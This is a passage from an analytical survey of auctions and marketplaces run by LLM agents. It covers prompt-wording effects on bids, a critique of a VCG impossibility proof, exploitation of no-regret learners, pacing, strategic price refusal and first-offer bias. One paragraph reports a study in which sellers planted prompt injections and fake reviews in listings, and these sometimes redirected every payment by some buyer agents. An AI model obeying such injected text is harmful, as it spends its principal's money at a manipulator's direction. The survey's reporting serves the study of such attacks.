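The errors here include deviations in both directions. The average signed deviation shrank from −$2.67 to −$1.13 with the payoff tree and to −$1.53 with the safety statement. Both improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons but fall just short of the usual threshold when corrected for all twenty texts the researchers tried. The harm from the second belief prompt could also be due to chance.

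Prompts about rivals seem to hurt because they lead the agent to try to outguess the other bidders, which is unnecessary under this rule. One belief prompt did reduce the average error, from $3.16 to $2.13. It told the agents that everyone was rational and asked which strategy all rational bidders would converge on. The result for the risk-averse personality should worry principals, because an honest bid is best here whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. An instruction to be careful with money may therefore make the principal miss good purchases.

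An agent's stated reasoning is a poor guide to whether a prompt has worked. None of the 600 plans written after the safety statement repeated its point, yet the bids improved. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43% but did not detectably change the bids.

### What more capable models did

The researchers ran a second panel with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average error was three cents, so there was nothing for the helpful prompts to correct. Many of the plans contained a correct argument that truthful bidding is the dominant strategy.

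But rewording the prompt's description of the rule caused large bidding errors in two of these models. The new text described the same second-price rule by telling each agent that its "price to win" was the highest bid by any other player, and that it would pay this price if its own bid was higher. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid truthfully, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, Sonnet 5 had correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, although the auction was second-price. An agent that makes this mistake with a value of $30 bids $20 instead of $30.

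Better reasoning stopped models from shading their bids, but they could still misidentify the type of auction. A marketplace that relies on truthful bids would need to test its description of the rules on the models its participants use, and retest it when those models change.

### Why a misreport may do no harm

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed second-price auctions with each of two models. Three bidders had values such as 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 only once. The bidder with the highest value still won all 60 auctions.

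The allocation depends only on who bids the most, and the lowest winning bid was still 10 above the runner-up's value. More generally, if every bid is within *e* of the bidder's value, a bidder can beat one with a higher value only when their values differ by at most 2*e*, so at most 2*e* of value is lost. Errors therefore change the winner most easily when the bidders' values are close, and the least value is lost in those cases.

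The price can be wrong even when the allocation is efficient. If the bidder with a value of 65 bids 55, the same agent wins but the seller receives 10 less. Albayaydh and Zhao scored only the winning bids, so their results do not show how often this happened. Overbidding is also risky, since a winner that bids 100 for an item worth 90 loses money if a rival bids 95. The winner here avoided that loss because its rivals' values were much lower.

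The results might also be worse in a market where bidders use different models. If all bidders shade their bids by 12%, the bidder with the highest value still wins. But a GPT-4o agent that values an item at $45 and bids $39.60, 12% less, loses to an agent that truthfully bids its value of $42. Albayaydh and Zhao used the same model for every bidder in an auction, as did Shah and colleagues, so neither experiment measures this loss.

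### Whether prompts break VCG

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that VCG itself fails for language models because one model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. Guo considers an agent that prefers outcome *a* under its actual prompt but would prefer *a*′ under another. According to Guo's proof, the agent can gain by falsely reporting the valuation it would have had under the other prompt.

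A small example can test that conclusion. Suppose an agent's job can run in the morning or the afternoon. Under its actual prompt, the agent values the morning at 5 and the afternoon at 3. Under the other prompt, it would value them at 3 and 9. The other participants together value the morning schedule at 10 and the afternoon schedule at 6. If the agent reports honestly, the market chooses the morning, for a total of 15 against 9. If it falsely reports the other prompt's values, the afternoon looks better, at 15 against 13.

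VCG charges each agent for the value that the others lose because it takes part. Guo's proof defines the payment with the opposite sign, as the others' value with the agent present minus their value without it, and subtracts this payment from the agent's payoff. The agent in the proof therefore gains from harming the others.

| Report | Schedule | Agent's value | VCG charge | Payoff under VCG | Payoff in Guo's proof |
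|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Morning | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| False | Afternoon | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 |

With the correct sign, the lie lowers the agent's payoff by 6, and the standard proof for VCG shows that lying would not help with any other numbers either. The construction therefore does not show that VCG fails for an agent whose valuation is fixed.

VCG requires each principal to have one valuation per auction, and Guo acknowledges this assumption. VCG doesn't require that valuation to stay the same when the principal's instructions change. If a principal first asks for speed and later for low cost, it has changed what it wants, so its honest bid should change too.

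A serious problem remains when rewording the prompt changes an agent's bids but not its principal's interests. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same kind of dollar value in its prompt before and after the rule was reworded, but after the rewording it bid far below that value. No payment rule can correct this, because bidding truthfully was already the most profitable choice. The wording may also come from someone with a stake in the result. A marketplace that earns more from high bids has a reason to look for descriptions of its rules that raise them.

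Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead of VCG. The clock experiments support this advice, but the reason is that clocks are easier to play, not that VCG's incentives fail. A clock also gives a shifting valuation more chances to affect the outcome, and Guo's bound on this kind of error grows with the number of decision points. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 left the clock at a price that differed from its value by an average of $2.12 under one prompt wording and $0.49 under another.

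In their auction experiments, all three teams also gave each bidder its value as a number in the prompt, whereas real agents have to estimate it. An agent buying a security report has to estimate what the report is worth to its principal, and the seller's agent has to estimate the cost of a job it hasn't done yet. If these estimates change with the wording of the request, even an agent that always bids its estimate may give the market the wrong value.

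## Auctions between agents that learn from past rounds

A service that costs a cent may sell to the same buyers thousands of times a day. An agent in such a market can learn how to bid from what its past bids earned, instead of working out the best bid from the rules, which some language models fail to do. Learning this way protects the agent in one precise sense, but it does not reliably produce the outcome the auction's designer planned.

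### Regret and mean-based learning

Suppose an agent takes part in *T* auctions and bids *b*ₜ in round *t*. Let *u*ₜ(*b*) be the payoff that a bid of *b* would have earned in that round, given the other bids. In symbols, the agent's regret against the best fixed bid is

*R*(*T*) = [max over *b* of Σₜ *u*ₜ(*b*)] − Σₜ *u*ₜ(*b*ₜ).

The no-regret property, that *R*(*T*)/*T* tends to zero or below, has to hold whatever the other bidders do.

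Such a learner has to randomize, because an opponent that can predict its next action can make that action worth 0 and every other action worth 1 (Hartline 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*). The standard solution is the multiplicative weights algorithm, which picks each bid with a probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(*U*/*h*), where *U* is the total that the bid would have earned so far, *h* is the highest possible payoff in one round and ε is the learning rate. If ε is 0.1, a bid whose total is 10*h* higher than another's is about 2.6 times as likely to be picked. With 100 possible bids and a well-chosen learning rate, the expected regret per round after 10,000 rounds is at most 4.3% of *h*.

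Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, a term from *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). A mean-based learner almost never picks an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Formally, if one action trails another by more than γ*T*, the learner picks the trailing action with probability at most γ, and γ tends to zero as *T* grows. Most standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

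### Low regret without competitive prices

The bids from all *T* rounds form a distribution over combinations of bids. If every bidder has low regret, none could have gained much by making one fixed bid throughout. Economists call a distribution with this property a coarse correlated equilibrium. Many different outcomes satisfy this condition.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example of a first-price auction in which two bidders each value an item at 1. Their bids match in each round, at 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal frequency, and a coin toss breaks the tie. Each bidder earns 0.271 per round on average. The table shows what a bidder would earn with a fixed bid just above each of the four levels.

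| Fixed bid | Share of rounds won | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 1/2 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 3/4 | 0.263 |
| 0.74 | all | 0.260 |

No fixed bid would do better than following the schedule, so neither bidder has any regret. But the seller receives only 0.46 per round, whereas in the ordinary equilibrium competition would raise the price to nearly 1. Two no-regret agents can sustain the schedule if each follows it until the other deviates, then switches to a standard algorithm.

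Mean-based learners would not keep to the schedule. A bid of 0.01 would have earned more in total than a bid of 0, so they would almost never bid 0. The lowest remaining bid would then be 0.46, and a bid of 0.47 would likewise have earned more. This would continue until both bids were close to 1.

### Why a principal may lie to its own agent

In a second-price auction, the seller can receive a low price even when the bidders are mean-based learners. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two multiplicative-weights agents whose principals valued an item at 1 and 0.5. If both agents had bid honestly, the first would have won and paid 0.5. In the simulation, it won almost every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average.

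The price is low because the losing agent stops learning. At first both agents bid almost at random, and the first agent finds that bids below 0.5 sometimes lose it a profitable purchase, so it soon stops making them. From then on the second agent loses no matter what it bids. Since all its bids earn zero, it has no reason to prefer any of them. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, with somewhat more of them near the top because of its few early wins, and these bids set the price.

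Kolumbus and Nisan proved that this happens for any two fixed values *v* > *w*, provided that both agents use multiplicative weights, bid in discrete steps and never bid above the value they were given. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, but an agent that is sure to lose does just as well with any lower bid, and the seller's revenue depends on which bid it makes. The result is a mild form of tacit collusion, simpler than the kind that lets Q-learners, a type of reinforcement learner, sustain high prices.

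A principal can exploit this by overstating its value to its own agent. Suppose it values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. If the principal reports its true value, its agent always loses, but if it reports 1, the agent wins almost every time at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the principal that values it less. The lie is profitable only while the rival reports less than about twice the liar's true value, because the average price is close to half the rival's report. In a reverse auction, the equivalent lie is for a principal to understate its cost to its agent.

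First-price auctions behave differently because the losing agent keeps getting useful feedback. The winner pays its own bid, so it earns more by lowering it. Once that bid drops below the losing agent's value, the losing agent can win at a profit, and it learns which bids do so. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if the bids of two mean-based agents with fixed values settle into a stable long-run pattern, the agent with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the second-highest value. Their principals therefore face the prices of an honest second-price auction and have no reason to lie to their agents. The proof assumes that the bids settle, as they did in the simulations.

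This advantage does not extend to every first-price format. When two advertising slots were for sale, one worth twice as much as the other, one principal benefited from exaggerating its value as much as possible and the other from reporting 54% of its true value. The principals then kept 89% of the total value, compared with 69% when both told their agents the truth.

A trial period may help in second-price auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan cite a result by Feng and colleagues that learners come to bid honestly if all of them first bid at random for long enough. But principals can also influence the outcome by paying one another's agents. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes payments under which the agent with the highest value always wins a second-price auction while the others bid zero and share a tiny reward.

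Users can also have an incentive to lie to their own agents outside auctions. In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2. If both firms are honest with their agents, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the lying firm earns 1/32. But if each firm tells the best lie given the other's, each earns only 1/50, less than if both were honest, and buyers gain from the lower price.

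### Mediating the choice of agents

Principals also choose which model to deploy and which tools to give it, and these choices affect one another. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a platform influence these choices before the agents meet. The platform could ban some options, pay principals to choose others, recommend combinations or control what information principals receive.

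In the first example, two principals bargain over a contract. Each picks an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. If the platform doesn't intervene, both pick the cheap model and the second adds the tool, for a total payoff of 7.80. Both would earn more with expensive models and no tool, for a total of 8.14. If the platform bans the tool, both still pick cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47, although the second principal's payoff falls slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85.

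Madmon and Tennenholtz also used recorded bargaining results for 13 language models. Restricting both sides to Gemini models raised total payoffs by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded one older Gemini model. With that model available, the restricted market had a second equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models and rewarding principals who complied raised the total by about 30%, and the rewards cost 10% of the original total.

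These calculations require the platform to know what every pair of agents would earn. A platform that sells its own models might also present a commercial restriction as a public benefit. A platform may be able to see which model a principal uses, but it cannot see whether the principal gave that model its true value. To deal with the lies in second-price auctions, the platform would probably have to change the auction or the learning algorithm instead.

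### A seller that knows how the buyer learns

So far the auction's rules have stayed fixed. Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can do much better against a mean-based buyer by changing the rules from round to round. Their example scales easily to 1,200 rounds.

The seller offers one unit of a service per round, worth 0.25 cents to the buying agent in half the rounds, 0.5 cents in a quarter of them and 1 cent in the rest. The agent sees the value each time but learns the price of a bid only after making it. It keeps a separate record for each value and makes the bid with the best total so far for the current value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 300 cents, for example by charging 1 cent and selling in a quarter of the rounds.

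Instead, the seller allows two bids. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 gets the service, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 cent after that.

| Value (cents) | Gain while free | What happens after the price rises | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | Loses 0.75 per purchase and stops at round 800 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 | Loses 0.5 per purchase and is back to zero at round 1,200 | 150 |
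| 1 | 150 | Breaks even on each purchase and keeps buying | 150 |

The seller earns 400 cents. The agent has no regret, because at each value it does as well as the best fixed bid. In the rounds when the service is worth 0.5 cents, for example, always bidding 1 and always bidding 0 both earn nothing in total. The agent could have kept 75 cents by stopping when the price rose, but the definition of regret excludes strategies that change over time.

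Braverman and colleagues proved that the seller can take almost the buyer's entire value, 600 cents here, by offering more bid options and timing the free and expensive periods separately for each option. The seller does not need to know how the buyer's values are distributed. The theorem assumes many rounds and a mean-based buyer that is willing to bid more than the service is worth to it. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends full extraction to several mean-based buyers.

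A buyer that never bids above its value is safer, but the seller can still exploit it. In the same example, the seller can accept only bids of 0.5 for the first 400 rounds, then also accept bids of 0.25. Buyers pay what they bid. When the service is worth 1 cent, the agent keeps bidding 0.5 to the end, because that bid built up a lead in total profit before the seller began accepting 0.25. The seller earns 350 cents.

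An x402 buyer can decline an excessive price, but it pays before it sees the work. A seller could presumably build a strong record with good work and then send worthless results, and an agent that chose providers by their average past payoff would be slow to leave. Sellers that learn prices from past sales are also vulnerable, because buyers can manipulate the pricing rule.

Noise in an agent's records does not reliably protect it. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a broad family of no-regret algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. It shows that an opponent that knows the algorithm and the learner's average response to the noise can, under certain conditions, gain an extra amount that grows like √*T* over *T* rounds. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), by the same researchers, had already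 found gains of this size without noise. Such gains become negligible per round as *T* grows, unlike those in Braverman and colleagues' auctions. Trade is not zero-sum, so low regret puts no comparable limit on what a seller can take.

### Learners that a seller cannot exploit

In the 1,200-round example, the agent kept buying at a loss because it kept a separate record for each value of the service. Its record for 0.25 cents led it to stop buying at round 800, but when the service was worth 0.5 cents, it bought until the end. Braverman and colleagues designed a learner that also has no regret relative to acting as it would have with a lower value. Against this learner, no strategy earns the seller appreciably more than the best fixed price.

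*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) describes a simpler fix that works with any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights. The agent keeps one record for its whole bidding strategy. It divides the distribution of its values into shares, one for each possible bid, with higher values assigned to higher bids. After each round, it calculates how its expected payoff would change if it moved a small part of the distribution from one bid to another, and gives these rates of change to the learning algorithm as rewards.

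Applied to the example, the method works as follows:

1. While the service is free, the agent soon bids 1 at every value. The next purchases it would give up are those worth 0.25 cents, so the record for bidding 1 grows by only 0.25 per round and reaches about 150.
2. After the price rises to 1 cent, the record falls by 0.75 per round and reaches zero near round 800.
3. The agent then stops buying at both 0.25 and 0.5 cents, and buys only when the service is worth 1 cent.

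The seller receives about 200 cents between rounds 600 and 800 and about 100 cents after that. The total is 300, the same as with the best fixed price.

Zhao's theorem covers any number of bidders. If they all use the method, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of Myerson's optimal auction (the truthful auction with the highest expected revenue) by at most a term that vanishes as *T* grows. The seller may change the auction every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bidder who bids zero pays nothing. Each round must be for a single item, and the bidders' values must be independent draws. Each bidder must know the distribution of its own values and, after every round, learn the auction's rules and the other bids. The theorem limits only the seller's revenue, so it does not rule out other kinds of manipulation.

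The seller may also want protection from bidders who learn to pay too little. One way to provide it is to require learners with low swap regret:

*S*(*T*) = [max over δ of Σₜ *u*ₜ(δ(*b*ₜ))] − Σₜ *u*ₜ(*b*ₜ).

Here δ is a rule that replaces each bid with another, such as "whenever I bid 0, bid 0.01 instead". In the rounds of the four-price schedule where both bidders bid 0, this rule would have raised a bidder's payoff from 0.5 to 0.99, so the schedule has high swap regret even though it has no ordinary regret.

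*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) gives an upper bound on how long this protection takes to work. The bound holds when values are fixed, nobody bids above value and bids are multiples of 1/*k* between 0 and 1. If all bidders use an algorithm with the lowest possible order of swap regret, then after roughly *k*⁵/ε² rounds the seller's average revenue differs from the second-highest value by at most 3/*k* plus a multiple of ε. Ignoring constants, that is about a trillion rounds for *k* = 100 and ε = 0.1, which is thousands of times the number of x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base in nine months. Prices rose faster than this in the paper's experiments.

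Second-price auctions can still produce low prices when agents have low swap regret. An agent that loses regardless of its bid has no swap regret either, so it can make the same low bids that reduced the price to 0.27.

### Budgets

The learners above have no budget limit, but a principal will often give its agent one. A common way to make the budget last is pacing, in which the agent multiplies its value for every job by the same multiplier to get its bid, and adjusts the multiplier over time. With a multiplier of 0.6, it bids 0.6 cents for a job worth 1 cent.

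In *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) studied repeated second-price auctions in which every bidder uses pacing. Some bidders maximize profit within a budget, and others maximize value while earning a required return on their spending. A bidder's regret is how far its result falls short of the best it could have achieved by choosing which auctions to win while meeting its budget or return requirement. They proved that no efficient procedure can guarantee every bidder both low regret and at most a small violation of its requirement, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for PPAD-hard problems such as finding a Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists generally expect that no fast algorithm exists for finding one.

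The proof first shows that a bidder whose multiplier keeps fluctuating has high regret. It then shows that if all the multipliers were stable, they would yield a pacing equilibrium, in which each multiplier is a best reply to the others. Computing such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. In simulations with only three bidders, two widely used kinds of pacing algorithm made the multipliers cycle, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

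The result holds even if one platform sets all the multipliers together, so a marketplace that supplies everyone's bidding agent cannot promise each principal a nearly optimal outcome in every market. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that most markets fail. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when all bidders use a certain kind of pacing, total welfare, with budgets taken into account, is at least half of the best possible.

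### How well language models fit the theorems

A prompted language model does not run any of these algorithms, so the theorems apply only as far as its behavior resembles one. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several models on standard learning problems and repeated games. In most cases, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but GPT-4 failed to achieve this in some simple cases. They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the people whose decisions appear in the training data, a model would behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, a mean-based algorithm that adds random noise to each option's past total and picks the highest. If those assumptions hold, a language model could have low regret and still lose almost everything to Braverman and colleagues' seller.

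Other experiments also suggest that language models learn in ways an opponent could exploit. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about a simple choice problem 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it still took the greedy option, the one with the best results so far. Reinforcement learning reduced regret in two smaller versions of the model. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) showed that one model could steer another's learning in repeated games just by playing against it. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proposes training models to reduce swap regret directly, but it analyzes a far simpler network than a commercial language model.

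A more capable model might escape the 1,200-round trap by noticing in its purchase history that the price had jumped, and leaving. The extraction theorem would then not apply, because the model would no longer be mean-based, but no theorem would guarantee it low regret either.

The assumptions of fixed values and identical items are reasonable for a standard data query, but not for custom software. Zhao's method also requires an agent to know the distribution of its principal's values, which it might estimate from past orders. In a permissionless market, no one can make every bidder adopt the method.

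A principal can more closely match the theorems' assumptions by having the language model estimate a job's value and a small program with a known learning algorithm choose the bid. The model then has the role of the principal in Kolumbus and Nisan's analysis, so in a second-price auction, a model that seeks profit may gain by giving its own bidding program a false value.

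## How agents exploit price-setting, ranking and timing rules

A seller that sets its prices from past sales gives buyers a reason to refuse offers they would otherwise accept. Suppose a buyer's agent values each call to a data service at 10 cents and plans two calls. The seller asks 5 cents for the first. The seller's software then raises the price to 9 cents if the agent accepts, or lowers it to 3 cents if the agent refuses.

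| First answer | Gain on first call | Next price | Gain on second call | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Refuse | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

If there were only one call, accepting any price below 10 would be best. Here the buyer's first answer determines the second price, so the usual proof of truthfulness, which assumes the buyer can't influence the price, doesn't apply. If a cent gained on the second call is worth γ cents now, accepting earns 5 + γ and refusing earns 7γ, so only a patient buyer, with γ above 5/6, does better by refusing.

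The same problem affects second-price auctions with a learned reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. When only one bidder turns up, that bidder pays the reserve. In a reverse auction, the reserve is the most the buyer will pay. If the buyer fits it to past bids, sellers have a reason to bid above their costs.

### Patient buyers and slow prices

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, worked out how much revenue a seller loses when a buyer acts strategically. In their model, the seller announces a pricing algorithm, and the buyer then picks its best strategy for all *T* rounds. The seller's strategic regret is the revenue it would have earned by charging the best fixed price to an honest buyer, minus what it actually earns. The buyer multiplies its gain in round *t* by a discount γₜ, and the sum of these discounts,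 *T*γ, is roughly the number of rounds the buyer cares about.

"Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers" (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) proves that for every pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom the seller's regret, the revenue it loses compared with facing a truthful buyer, is at least *T*γ/12. Here *T*γ is the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all rounds, and values and prices lie between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds, *T*γ is about 100 for a buyer that discounts by 1% per round, so the minimum loss is about 8, which is negligible per round. For a buyer that doesn't discount, *T*γ is 10,000 and the minimum loss is 833. A seller facing such a buyer can still learn its values by posting random prices, but it cannot profit from what it learns.

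An ordinary no-regret algorithm does not protect a seller from a buyer that refuses prices strategically. If the buyer values the service at 10 but accepts only prices below 1, the algorithm will lower the price below 1. The seller has no regret in the ordinary sense, because it would have sold nothing to this buyer at any higher fixed price. An algorithm that learns faster lowers the price sooner.

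Amin and colleagues had online advertising in mind, where buyers are impatient because the value of showing someone an ad fades quickly. An agent that buys data thousands of times a day probably cares about its next hundred purchases almost as much as the current one, so it is closer to a patient buyer.

One remedy is to change prices slowly. The simpler of Amin and colleagues' two algorithms starts at the highest price and lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal, about 1% for 10,000 rounds. At a price of 5 cents, a refusal then costs the buyer in the example 5 cents and saves it 0.05 cents on each later call, so the buyer needs more than 100 later calls to come out ahead. The other algorithm works in phases of doubling length. It tries each price for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. Refusals during the rest of the phase don't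 affect future prices, and to mislead the seller during the trial rounds, the buyer must give up many good purchases. Both algorithms work only if the buyer's horizon is short compared with the number of rounds.

The seller can also set each buyer's price from the behavior of other buyers. Refusing an offer then costs the buyer in the example 5 cents and gains it nothing. This works only if the other buyers value the service similarly and are separate parties. An operator with two wallets could refuse offers with one to lower the price for the other.

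### Quality scores

A seller can also manipulate the market's estimate of its quality when that estimate is based on the seller's past jobs. In the scoring auction described earlier, seller E bid its cost of 11 for work worth 25, which gave it a score (quality minus price) of 14. Suppose its rival is now seller F, which does work worth 15 at a cost of 5, for a score of 10. If both bid honestly, E wins and receives 15, the price at which its score would equal F's, and the buyer gains 10.

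F can do better by investing in its score:

1. It bids just under 1, which gives it a score just above 14. It wins and receives 1.
2. It spends 11 on the job instead of 5 and delivers work worth 24, for a loss of 10.
3. The market raises its estimate of F's quality to 24. F now bids its true cost of 5, wins with a score of 19 and receives 10.
4. F goes back to its ordinary work and earns 5 per job until the estimate falls.

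The buyer gets a bargain on the first job but gains only 5 on each later one. After three later jobs, F is 5 better off than under honest bidding, and the buyer is 2 worse off. Where ratings are easy to fake, F could skip the good first job.

The remedies for learned prices work less well here. Averaging the score over many jobs reduces the effect of one excellent job, but it also lets a seller with a good record deliver poor work for longer before its score drops. The market also can't estimate F's quality from other sellers' work.

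Advertising markets have a version of this problem because they rank ads partly by an estimated click rate. Moshe Babaioff, Yogeshwer Sharma and Aleksandrs Slivkins showed in 2009 that a truthful mechanism for this setting essentially has to test the ads first, showing each one a number of times that doesn't depend on the bids, and then rank them using what it learned. A market for agents would similarly give every new seller some trial jobs, whatever it bids. That would stop F from buying its way into the first job, but F could still work harder during the trial than after it.

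### The first offer to arrive

In some markets, a seller can win just by answering quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market in which language models represent both customers and businesses, which are invented restaurants and contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions and pays for one of the proposals they send. An order is worth twice the average price of the requested items to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models.

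When the search returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. With ordinary keyword search, longer lists of results made the outcome worse. In the restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

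Buying agents accepted the first proposal to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, but GPT-4.1 was an exception in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Position in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, whatever their order. The agents seem able to compare options on a list, but they often accept one offer before others arrive.

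These rates do not show how much better a late offer would have to be to win, and accepting the first of several similar offers is reasonable. But a seller can exploit the habit of accepting the first offer by sending a quick, expensive proposal before its rivals reply. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all proposals until a deadline and showing them together.

Speed may also influence the price. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a session anchored later ones. Even agents on the other side of the market opened close to it, although they could have started with a more ambitious offer and revised it later.

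The closest tests on newer models vary the order of a list, not when offers arrive. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models, including GPT-5.4, thousands of choices between hotels, showing each set in both orders. Five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 passed a loose screen that allowed up to 85%. So the larger models mostly consider the whole list, but it is unclear whether they would wait for a second offer.

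### What a sentence in a listing is worth

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some used fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like a system instruction to choose that business. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two of the small models, injections often redirected every payment to the business that used them.

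A seller can also influence agents with ordinary marketing. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this influence in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added one sentence to one product's listing, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the price increase for headphones, as a percentage.

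| Sentence | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the stock warning 95% of the time, so a test without price differences would have made the warning look powerful. A true sales figure is information about a product, so paying a premium for it isn't necessarily a mistake. The measured premiums are rough. For the best-seller sentence on GPT-4o, they ranged from 10% to over 26% across six pairs of headphones.

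### When the platform and its sellers both learn

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and six sellers that each use Q-learning to learn from their own profits and never communicate. The platform decides how much sellers' payments count in the ranking, which products get a badge and whether to add a decoy that makes another product look good. The sellers decide how aggressively to optimize their descriptions and how much to pay for prominence. The buyer's agent is a fixed formula, not a language model. It scores products on quality and price, adds bonuses for high positions, badges and persuasive text, and chooses high-scoring products more often.

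| Who learns | Change in customers' surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The combined loss would be 17.4% if the two effects were independent. It is more than twice that because persuasive text works best near the top of the list, and sellers of poor products can buy those positions when the platform ranks by payment. When the platform ranks by quality, better sellers earn more per sale and can afford more persuasion, so the text tends to steer customers toward better products. Affonso calls the combined effect vertical tacit collusion because parties at different levels of the market exploit the same biases without any agreement.

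Affonso also fixed the weight of payments in the ranking and let only the sellers learn. Their learning helped customers at every weight up to 0.67, but at a weight of 1, where quality no longer counted, it caused a loss of 69.2%. Affonso tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the simulation does not show where the harm begins.

The size of these losses depends heavily on the formula Affonso used to simulate the buyer's agent. In that formula, moving from second place to first has the same effect as a price cut of 1.33, although the most expensive product costs only 0.49. Buecheler and colleagues found that first place in a list of two offsets a price difference of at most 3.2% for models that respond to price, but more than 80% for two small models that mostly ignored price. Affonso's simulated agent resembles those two small models. When Affonso replaced it with an agent that judged only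 quality and price, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

### Why honest bids do not prevent this

A truthful auction doesn't constrain what sellers write in their listings. In the security check example, A's cost is 0.4 cents and B's is 0.6 cents. Suppose B adds a sentence to its listing that makes the buyer's agent treat B's bid as 0.3 cents lower than it is. The market picks the lowest adjusted bid and pays the winner the highest bid that would still have won.

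| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A's adjusted bid | 4 | 4 |
| B's adjusted bid | 6 | 3 |
| Winner | A | B |
| Payment | 6 | 7 |
| Cost of the work | 4 | 6 |

Both sellers bid their true costs in both columns, and neither could gain by changing its bid. The buyer still pays more, and the work costs more to do. A platform that chooses the ranking has even more influence, because it chooses the rule for allocating work based on honest bids.

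A principal could reduce the effect by having the language model extract a few checkable facts from each listing, such as response time, and having a simple program compare these facts and the bids. The program would ignore claims about popularity unless the principal had asked for popular services.

### When an auctioneer will follow its own rules

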